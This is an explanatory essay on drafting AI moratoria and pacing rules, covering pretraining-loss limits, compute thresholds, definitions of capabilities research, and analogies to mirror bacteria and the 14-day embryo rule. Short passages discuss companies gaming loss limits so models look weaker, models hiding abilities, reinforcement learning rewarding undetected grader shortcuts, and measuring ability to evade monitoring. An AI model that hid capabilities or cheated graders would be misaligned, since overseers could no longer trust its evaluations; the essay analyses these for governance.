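Suppose a regulator did have a fairly good test for the prohibited property. All the numbers in this example are invented. The regulator tests 200 models, of which 4 have the property. The test catches 90% of the models that have it and clears 95% of those that don't. On average, the results would be:

| | Has the property | Lacks the property | Total |
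|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 3.6 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Test clears the model | 0.4 | 186.2 | 186.6 |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 |

Only about 27% of the flagged models are dangerous. A regulator who stopped every flagged model would stop nearly three harmless ones for each dangerous one, and the developers of the harmless models would have good reason to complain. Even then, the test may fail at its main job of catching every dangerous model. The chance of catching all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of missing at least one.

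A more sensitive test would miss fewer dangerous models but could raise more false alarms. If it caught 99% of the dangerous models but cleared only 80% of the rest, the chance of missing at least one would fall to 4%, but there would be about 39 false alarms. The results also depend on how common the property is. If 40 of the 200 models had it, 82% of the original test's alarms would be correct, but the regulator would almost certainly miss at least one dangerous model.

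These calculations assume that the test errs independently on each model. But it may fail for the same reason on models with similar training. In the extreme case, the test would either catch all four models or miss them all, with a 10% chance of missing them.

Nobody knows the two error rates for a real test of a dangerous capability. To estimate them, evaluators would need models they already knew had the property. Rowe and Martin's team had a similar known case in the 1970s, when it injected mice with bare viral DNA to confirm that its method could detect an infection. Evaluators could train a model in a harmless version of a dangerous skill and check whether the test detects it, but the result might not apply to a model that acquired the real skill another way.

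### Pretraining loss and its formula

Pretraining loss avoids some of these difficulties because it needs no tasks, graders or human times. Evaluators take text that the model did not see in training and measure how well the model predicts it. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the evaluators record the probability of the token that really came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the rest of the calculation: take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. In symbols:

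L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

*N* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, given the tokens before it. *L* is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^L. If a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the loss would be about 1.46 and the perplexity about 4.3. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

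A model's loss depends partly on how the text is split into tokens. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 270. If one company's software splits the passage into 300 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If another company's software splits it into 250 larger tokens and its model predicts the passage equally well overall, the loss is 1.08. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they have to know that a correction is necessary.

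Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. A model trained on a lot of program code will predict code better than one trained mainly on novels. To compare companies' models, an outsider would have to run them all on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

### OpenAI's figures and proposal

Companies had treated their loss figures as trade secrets. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) conceded that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but judged it worthwhile because the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. He thinks most modern AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, so loss is the best measure to watch for progress.

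overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the numbers. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. By Raschka's formula, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76. It is a modest change in prediction for such a large change in what the models can do.

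OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

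The exact multiple is somewhat uncertain because it depends on a handful of models released in less than a year. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, collected other doubts. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for the change. OpenAI also admitted that its sample of unseen code was small. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thought possible but unlikely. Some acceleration is probably real, because the change is so large and because Pachocki describes the same models as making new discoveries.

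Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". He did not give a number for any limit, specify a milestone, or say who would judge whether a company had kept its promise. He listed four difficulties: comparing companies is hard, loss does not correspond to any particular danger, it does not reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

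### How a company could get around the limit

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version of the idea for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In it, nobody would train a model with lower perplexity than today's models for at least a few months.

Under this rule a company would want its model to look bad at prediction, which is much easier to arrange than the good scores companies normally want. The group's deliberately silly example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give the next Z in a text a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its loss would be infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. Any auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones probably exist, so auditors would have to read the training code and examine the data.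 They might also briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

Auditors could not always tell cheating from ordinary research. A company might have good scientific reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text instead of continuing it, yet either change could make its loss figures meaningless. Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be quite unclear what counts as gaming in such cases. Someone would have to rule on them, as the NIH committee did on weakened strains.

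The group also warned of overhang, since companies could keep discovering better training methods that they were not yet allowed to use. The group still supported the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. They thought people would notice the worst cheating and could then improve the rule. If companies followed even a flawed standard, people could also add further limits to it. But the group preferred other ways of slowing AI, and would have liked this one much better if it had also restricted the search for new pretraining methods.

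### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, he thought, it had three drawbacks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, sets them out:

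- Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning.
- A company can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or how it formats the evaluation.
- A cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

For the first of these, Kaplan compared losses with scores on the AECI, a capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's models differed more:

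| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, largely through reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 in early 2025 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress in that time came from work after pretraining.

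In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, tried to estimate how much progress a cap would miss. He used 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. Progress without improvement in loss was therefore about 52% as fast as normal progress, with a 95% interval from 35 to 75%.

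If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would carry over to closed models, especially if a cap meant companies could improve them only after pretraining. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages and other text instead of code, so it avoids a common objection to OpenAI's graph, that newer models do better on code because developers train them on more of it.

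The third drawback Kaplan describes is harder to assess. Reinforcement learning can reward shortcuts that the grader doesn't detect, so shifting effort towards it could make models less trustworthy as well as more capable. But companies are already investing heavily in reinforcement learning, even without a cap. A cap would do harm in this way only if it increased the total amount of reinforcement learning, or if the added danger outweighed the benefit of weaker base models. Neither Ivanov's data nor Kaplan's examples can show that either condition would hold.

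### What a loss limit could support

Developers can predict the loss of a planned training run fairly well from its size and data, so they would usually know in advance whether it would break a loss limit. The criteria in Berg's 1974 letter similarly let a biologist tell from the plan of an experiment whether she had to wait. Scores on dangerous tasks are much harder to predict. A loss limit would also stop a model before reinforcement learning has taught it to act on its own. And it would address a weakness of limits on training compute, since a more efficient method can reach a lower loss with the same number of operations. Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible pacing schemes.

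It is much harder to infer a model's danger from its loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said of OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's guess about 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, and he did not explain why 0.71 should be acceptable if 0.69 is not. This troubles Larsen and colleagues less than most critics because they want AI to slow down immediately, so they don't need to find the exact point at which it becomes dangerous. Anyone who would pause only at a specified level of danger would still have to find that point.

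They also consider it plausible that a company could use reinforcement learning alone to turn an existing base model into an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, and that this AI could then help build something smarter despite the cap. A regulator therefore could not treat a loss above the limit as evidence that a model is safe, though a loss below it would be a sound reason to stop a training run and investigate. The limit would slow one of the main sources of progress, and outsiders with enough access could check it.

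Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Pachocki had from the start asked for limits on "perplexity and other measurements". According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These measures track what people fear more closely than loss does, but most are newer and depend more on the judgement of whoever collects them.

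A rule could set limits on both loss and a capability index, and require a halt when a model crosses either one. In early 2025, a loss limit of 0.89 would have caught GPT-4.5, and an AECI limit of 145 would have caught o3. The index would be available only after training, and its margin of error would leave borderline cases open to dispute. Both limits would also give companies a reason to make their models look weaker than they are, so auditors would need access to the training process as well as the scores.

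## Writing the prohibition: outcomes, capabilities, activities or inputs

A limit on pretraining loss applies to a measurement of a trained model. A moratorium could instead forbid a disastrous outcome, a dangerous capability, an aim, a kind of research or the use of more than a set amount of computing power. Each rule requires a developer to know something different to comply, and each stops some harmless work or lets some dangerous work through.

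Drafters have many terms to choose from. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Different terms describe the system's form, how developers might arrive at it, how it would change society or which dangerous things it could do. This vocabulary has not led to agreed rules. Pacing is a popular idea, but Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". Leicht expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version unless somebody works out a better one first.

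### Forbidding the outcome

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines artificial superintelligence as any AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition covers the systems the drafters fear most and almost nothing else. But to apply it, a developer would have to know before training whether the finished model could kill everyone. A developer who thinks the danger is exaggerated would honestly conclude that it could not, and would go ahead with training.

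The lawyer Katalina Hernández argues that definitions of this kind take effect too late. If a system is illegal because it leads to human extinction, a court could apply the law only after the extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce it. She would ban earlier steps and make companies strictly liable, so that a company breaks the law by taking one of those steps, whatever it intended and whether or not anyone has been harmed. European data protection law already works this way in part, since regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data.

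She also wants the line to be precise, because companies will work right up to it, just as multinationals follow tax law while paying far less than legislators expected. Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses specific figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg a distance of 300 km. For AI, she suggests drawing lines at autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception, purely as illustrations.

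One objection is that the law routinely uses vague terms, and courts can still tell murder from manslaughter. Hernández answers that society survives a wrong verdict in a murder trial. As for timing, a ban on systems that *could* destroy humanity applies before any harm occurs, just as a ban on keeping explosives applies before anything blows up. But inspectors would lack evidence, because nobody can yet identify a model with this power the way an inspector can identify explosives.

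The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and plans its inspections to detect whether that much has gone missing. Countries can lawfully hold more, and some hold tonnes. The missile figures come from export guidelines. These numbers work well because inspectors can weigh plutonium and engineers can calculate a missile's range. "Systematic deception" has no such unit, so a threshold for it would bring back the measurement problem Hernández wants to avoid.

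She is right, though, that an outcome cannot be the operative part of the rule. Naming the outcome can still state the rule's purpose, which helps people decide whether an unforeseen method falls under the narrower limits. The *Tentative Draft* does this by forbidding both superintelligence and activities that materially advance towards it, which it lists in later articles.

### Rules that miss their purpose

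A prohibition that applies well before the harm occurs will match that harm imperfectly. A rule is misspecified when its wording forbids or permits the wrong conduct for its purpose. It may be over-inclusive, forbidding harmless conduct, or under-inclusive, permitting harmful conduct, and many rules are both.

In the 1990s, the American government restricted computer exports to keep certain countries from getting machines that would help them design weapons. It identified those machines by their theoretical operations per second, and exporters could always find out whether a computer was over a limit. But as chips improved, the limits had less and less to do with weapons. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded one of them. Meanwhile, a foreign weapons laboratory could get the performance it wanted by connecting many ordinary computers, each below the limit. The government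 raised the limits repeatedly, and in 2006 it replaced the measure itself.

Lawmakers can avoid this by writing a standard, a broad instruction such as "take reasonable care", and leaving an official or a court to apply it. A standard adapts better to new technology, but people may not learn what it requires until someone rules on their case. This delay is a serious drawback for a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and for a government that would learn of a mistake only after the model existed.

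### Forbidding a capability

Capability rules target what people fear more directly than compute limits do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs "above a specified capability level" appear. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a procedure in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model has one, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume only after studying the capability and taking adequate precautions.

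A ban on dangerous capabilities would allow a huge model that only forecasts the weather and stop a small one that was unusually good at designing pathogens. A limit on computing power might get both cases wrong. But under a capability ban, a developer learns whether it has to stop only after building the model. By then someone could steal it, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that governments would have to control how people run such a model as well as how they train new ones.

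Forecasts can give some notice before a model crosses a capability threshold. METR's *pre frontier safety framework* is a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable. A company using it estimates how much training compute its models would need to exceed the capability thresholds, and adopts stricter measures once a model crosses one. The thresholds are benchmark scores, set low because simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities".

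A low threshold also helps because it is hard to show that a model cannot do something. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, published by the research group FAR.AI, gives an absurd example. A model that fails to guess your password by looking at you may still be dangerous, although one that succeeded would be terrifying. To be convincing, evaluators would need tasks that cover many kinds of attack. Small details of the setup can also determine whether a test, such as persuading someone to give to charity, is trivially easy or practically impossible.

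Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposed looking for simpler abilities that come before the dangerous ones. A regulator could then act while a model was still below the prohibited level. But this works only if the abilities appear in that order. If a new training method produced the dangerous ability without the expected precursor, the regulator would get no warning.

### Judging by intent

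A rule about intent would be the easiest for an honest developer to follow, because the developer only has to know its own aims. A moratorium could exempt alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue, and forbid research that aims at greater capability. It could use the definition in *defining alignment research*, which counts work as alignment research if the researcher's goals are "primarily about how to make AIs aligned".

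Good intentions do not prevent dangerous results. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. These researchers wanted AI to do what people ask. The same method made ChatGPT useful enough to attract a mass market, which paid for much larger models. A rule based on intent would have permitted their work. It would also give every company a reason to describe its work as safety research, and outsiders would struggle to show that the description was false.

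Under the *Tentative Draft*, AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors therefore don't have to prove intent, and a government accused of a breach could not defend itself by saying that it had only wanted a better translation system. But the presumption is only as fair as the limits it depends on. Intent may be more useful for deciding the penalty, since a company that miscounted its operations deserves a lighter one than a company that hid a data centre.

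### An agreement that limits both compute and research

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", a much higher threshold than the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. But they want to stop earlier, before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, and their working rules don't require inspectors to judge how intelligent an AI is.

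The first set of rules limits training compute:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Strict Threshold", the agreement prohibits training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, and the authorities monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, the "Monitored Threshold", a developer needs no approval.

A developer can work out the number in advance. For a standard language model, a common estimate is:

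training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of adjustable values) × (number of tokens)

Training a model with 70 billion adjustable values on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, and the developer would need approval. With 3 trillion tokens, it would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the run would be illegal. Bas, in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, favours compute as a starting point because it helps to predict what a model can do and can be measured, verified and traced by officials. But Bas warns that officials would have to update the threshold periodically.

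The Strict Threshold is low enough that two models already close to the frontier in 2025 exceed it. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think a threshold that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. The threshold is openly over-inclusive and would stop many runs that would have produced only ordinary chatbots.

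The *Tentative Draft* sets the same two thresholds and adds a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training. These rules cover training that a limit on pretraining loss would miss. The draft also specifies how to count operations, so that a company cannot shrink its total by using less precise arithmetic.

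The agreement's second set of rules would stop research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify, with explicit exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they consider it unavoidable because capabilities grow through both more compute and better algorithms. If governments limited only compute, researchers would find ways to get more out of each operation, and if they limited only research, companies could build larger models with existing methods.

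They give three reasons why research would undermine a compute limit. The first is gradual progress, which has cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. The second is sudden progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of gradual progress, and another invention like it might come with little warning. The third is that someone might find a way to build AI that does not use deep learning and needs far less compute, in which case the thresholds would hardly matter.

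Obeying the research rules would be much harder than counting operations. Suppose a university group finds a more efficient way to train a model that reads X-rays. The same method may work equally well for a general-purpose model, but the group may not know this until someone tries it. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and they would allow only methods from a list in runs that need approval. A developer can check a list, but it would also block good ideas not yet on it, and somebody would have to decide which ones to add.

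### How quickly a compute limit loses its force

We can use the yearly factor of three to calculate what would happen if the agreement kept its compute limits but did not restrict research. The agreement also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or equivalent computing power, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their rated speed, would perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

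| Years of progress | Operations needed to match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today | Time on 16 unmonitored H100s | Rule for a run of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4 years | Approval needed |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months | Approval needed |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | Approval needed |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks | Approval needed |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days | Approval needed |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6 days | No approval needed |

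At first the rules work well together. Anyone secretly trying to reach the Strict Threshold with a permitted number of chips would need four years. But after a little more than four years of progress at a factor of three a year, a developer could, without telling anybody, produce a model as capable as the largest one now allowed. At a factor of six, this would take just over two and a half years. DeepSeek-R1 is now four times over the limit, but at a factor of three, an equally capable model within the limit would be possible after about 15 months.

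Governments could keep lowering the thresholds. Under the *Tentative Draft*, the head of a new international agency could do so immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a council of 15 states approved it. Lowering the thresholds would be politically harder than adjusting the old export controls. Those controls became too strict as computers improved, so manufacturers had good reason to press for higher limits. An AI threshold becomes too loose over time, and no industry is likely to lobby for a lower one. Lower thresholds would also eventually cover home computers, and Scher and colleagues say monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

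A compute threshold can be too high to cover models that advance the frontier. Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety disclosures, uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for a frontier model. A moratorium with the same threshold would have allowed Anthropic to train most of the models it released in 2026.

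The figures are less of a problem for a limit of 10²⁴. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for instance, would exceed it by a factor of 50. Kaplan gave only an upper bound for most models, so his statement does not show that anyone could train a frontier model within the agreement's limit. It does suggest that regulators should see a company's records instead of relying on outside estimates.

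Kaplan also believes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, which supports the case for restricting research as well as compute. He calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is compatible with this view because researchers need a great deal of compute to find better algorithms. They may run thousands of experiments, each far below any threshold for a single training run. A government that wanted to slow this work could limit the total compute a company uses for it, but would first have to define which experiments count toward the limit.

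### Counting "capabilities activities"

Definitions by activity can be hard to apply. Kaplan wants to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems with nobody in control. A law against this would have to specify how much humans must do. If they merely approve whatever the AI proposes, the work may go almost as fast as it would without them.

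Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that a regulator or a company could use to restrict research compute. They wanted it to meet three conditions:

- Cutting the compute spent on these activities should slow AI progress substantially.
- It should still do so if companies rearrange or relabel their work to avoid the limit.
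- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it really helps capabilities.

The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition, so that companies can redirect compute from capabilities to safety. They also want outsiders to have access to models, because access spreads power and shows people what the models can do. Their scheme therefore exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If these exemptions prove too hard to judge, they suggest removing one or both and counting the work as capabilities.

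They also write that "false-positives are better than false-negatives," meaning that it is more acceptable to count harmless work as capabilities research than to exempt work that speeds up AI. Criminal courts rightly have the opposite preference, since a false positive there can send an innocent person to prison. The harm here is smaller because, under a cap, a company can still carry out a misclassified project by using part of its allowance. The burden is real but limited, as it was for a biologist in 1976 who had to do a harmless experiment in a P3 laboratory.

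Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, take Westover and Sheffield's approach further. They count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities from 66% to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

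Three invented projects show where the criteria lead.

In the first, a company adapts a finished model to process claims for an insurer. This would probably be exempt because it looks like narrow product development. But Larsen and Dean classify compute as capabilities compute if its output feeds back into training. If the company later trains its next general model on records of the claims work, it would have to count the compute that produced those records.

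In the second case, a company uses reinforcement learning to make its main model better at programming, and calls this product development because programmers will pay for it. This should count as capabilities research, because the ability is broad and the company's own researchers could use it to build the next model. An exemption would fail the test about relabelling, since customers would buy almost any improvement to a general model.

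The third project is the hardest to classify. A safety team builds a tool that detects when a model in training has found a way to cheat its grader. The tool could prevent a company from training dishonest models, but it would also make reinforcement learning more effective, because the grader would reward fewer shortcuts and more real successes. Larsen and Dean would count it as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield prefer false positives, so they would probably count it too, unless the team can keep the work narrow, for example by testing the tool only on old models and never using it to train new ones. The rule would therefore make some of the most useful safety research compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same limited compute.

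*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) still gives a reason to be strict. Gan, an economist, modelled a laboratory that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Reserving compute for safety before anyone knew which methods would work had little downside in the model, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. In one version, development at full speed led to catastrophe 75% of the time, and moving compute from customers to safety early on reduced this to 51%. These percentages come from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The exception for work that also advances capabilities matters for projects like the grader tool, because a company that labelled such work as safety research could use compute reserved for safety to speed up AI.

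Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is reasonable if the aim is to slow a company down, since small experiments are a small part of its work, but it would be a poor basis for a complete halt. A researcher may have an idea as valuable as the transformer without using much compute, which is why Scher and colleagues propose to restrict research. Any version of the scheme also needs someone to check which chips did which work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research depends on such checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

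### Mirror-image bacteria: an exact property and a disputed line

An exact definition of the prohibited property would not settle all these arguments. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror-image bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Nobody has made one, but a chemist could easily tell it from an ordinary bacterium.

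In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check, so both might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, wrote that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was not real.

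A ban on only the finished organism would take effect at the last step, when one escape might be irreversible, so the dispute is about which earlier research to stop. Chemists already make small mirror-image molecules, some of which are promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The 38 scientists did not want to prevent that work. A mirror-image ribosome is a harder case. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could produce large mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. In 2022 Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu, at Westlake University in China, made a mirror-image enzyme that could produce the RNA parts of such a ribosome. Stopping before anyone completes the ribosome would leave a wide safety margin but give up some possible medicines. Research on building ordinary cells from scratch is even further from the danger,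 but someone could later repeat a successful recipe with mirror-image parts.

Biologists drawing this line can at least list many of the parts a cell needs and see which ones nobody has yet made in mirror form. AI researchers have no such list for superintelligence, so they cannot tell how many steps remain. That is a good reason for Scher and colleagues to set their limit below models that people already use.

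## Prohibiting what no test can show: embryos and artificial consciousness

A chemist could recognise a mirror-image bacterium, but no instrument can show whether an embryo has the moral standing of a person or whether a machine has experiences. Two people may agree on every physical fact about the embryo or the machine and still disagree on these questions. Britain has nevertheless had a legal limit on embryo research since 1990, and it works largely because researchers only have to count days. Nobody has yet found anything comparable to count for Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium on artificial consciousness.

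### Fourteen days

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The same technique gave scientists embryos to study. A year later the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare cautiously supported such research, on condition that nobody kept an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. According to *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*, the limit seemed more than long enough, because scientists still struggled to keep embryos alive outside the body.

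A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. It addressed the practical question of how late in an embryo's development researchers may use it and then destroy it. The committee declined to say when a person's life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* quotes its view that the answers to such questions are "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". In 1990 Parliament made it a crime to keep a human embryo in a laboratory beyond the limit.

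The committee's scientific case came largely from the embryologist Anne McLaren, according to *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts*. That case relied on the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears around day 14 or 15. Before then, one embryo can still split into twins and two can merge into one, so it is hard to say that a particular individual exists yet. The streak also appears shortly before the nervous system starts to form. *Why our current embryo experimentation laws are like a medical school toilet*, a science-writing essay, puts the start of neural development at about day 17 and says the committee subtracted a few days to guard against any possibility of pain.

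Neither reason proves that an embryo gains moral standing on day 14. Someone who believes a person exists from fertilisation will object to research on day 2, while someone who thinks a person needs a working brain would allow it well after day 14. The limit was a compromise, and in 1984 the second group gave up almost nothing because they could not yet do the experiments it ruled out.

Warnock defended the number on practical grounds, saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*). A laboratory records when it created an embryo and when it stopped the culture, and an inspector can compare the two entries without taking a view on what an embryo is. Embryos develop at different speeds, so the law requires research to stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever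 comes first (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, 2025). Almost every country whose rules specifically permit embryo research has adopted some version of the limit, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*.

### When researchers reached the limit

For more than three decades nobody could grow embryos long enough to break the limit, so the good record of compliance showed little about whether researchers took it seriously. Then in 2016, one team in the United States and another in Britain grew human embryos for almost two weeks. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that both stopped by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The law bound the British team, but the American team was following only an international norm, so its decision is better evidence that researchers took the limit seriously, although it gave up only whatever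 extra days the embryos might have survived.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, removed the growth of human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work without setting a new limit. It asked academies, funders and regulators to discuss the matter with the public, and suggested that where public support and local law allowed, a specialised review committee could judge projects individually.

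Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, has since recommended letting researchers apply case by case to grow embryos for up to 28 days, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Parliament would have to change the time limit and remove or amend the reference to the primitive streak, which would otherwise still end each experiment at about two weeks. Supporters offer a new visible marker. Briefly's *Human embryo research* describes it as the closure of the neural tube, from which the brain and spinal cord develop, and argues that the extra two weeks come before neurons and sensations arise.

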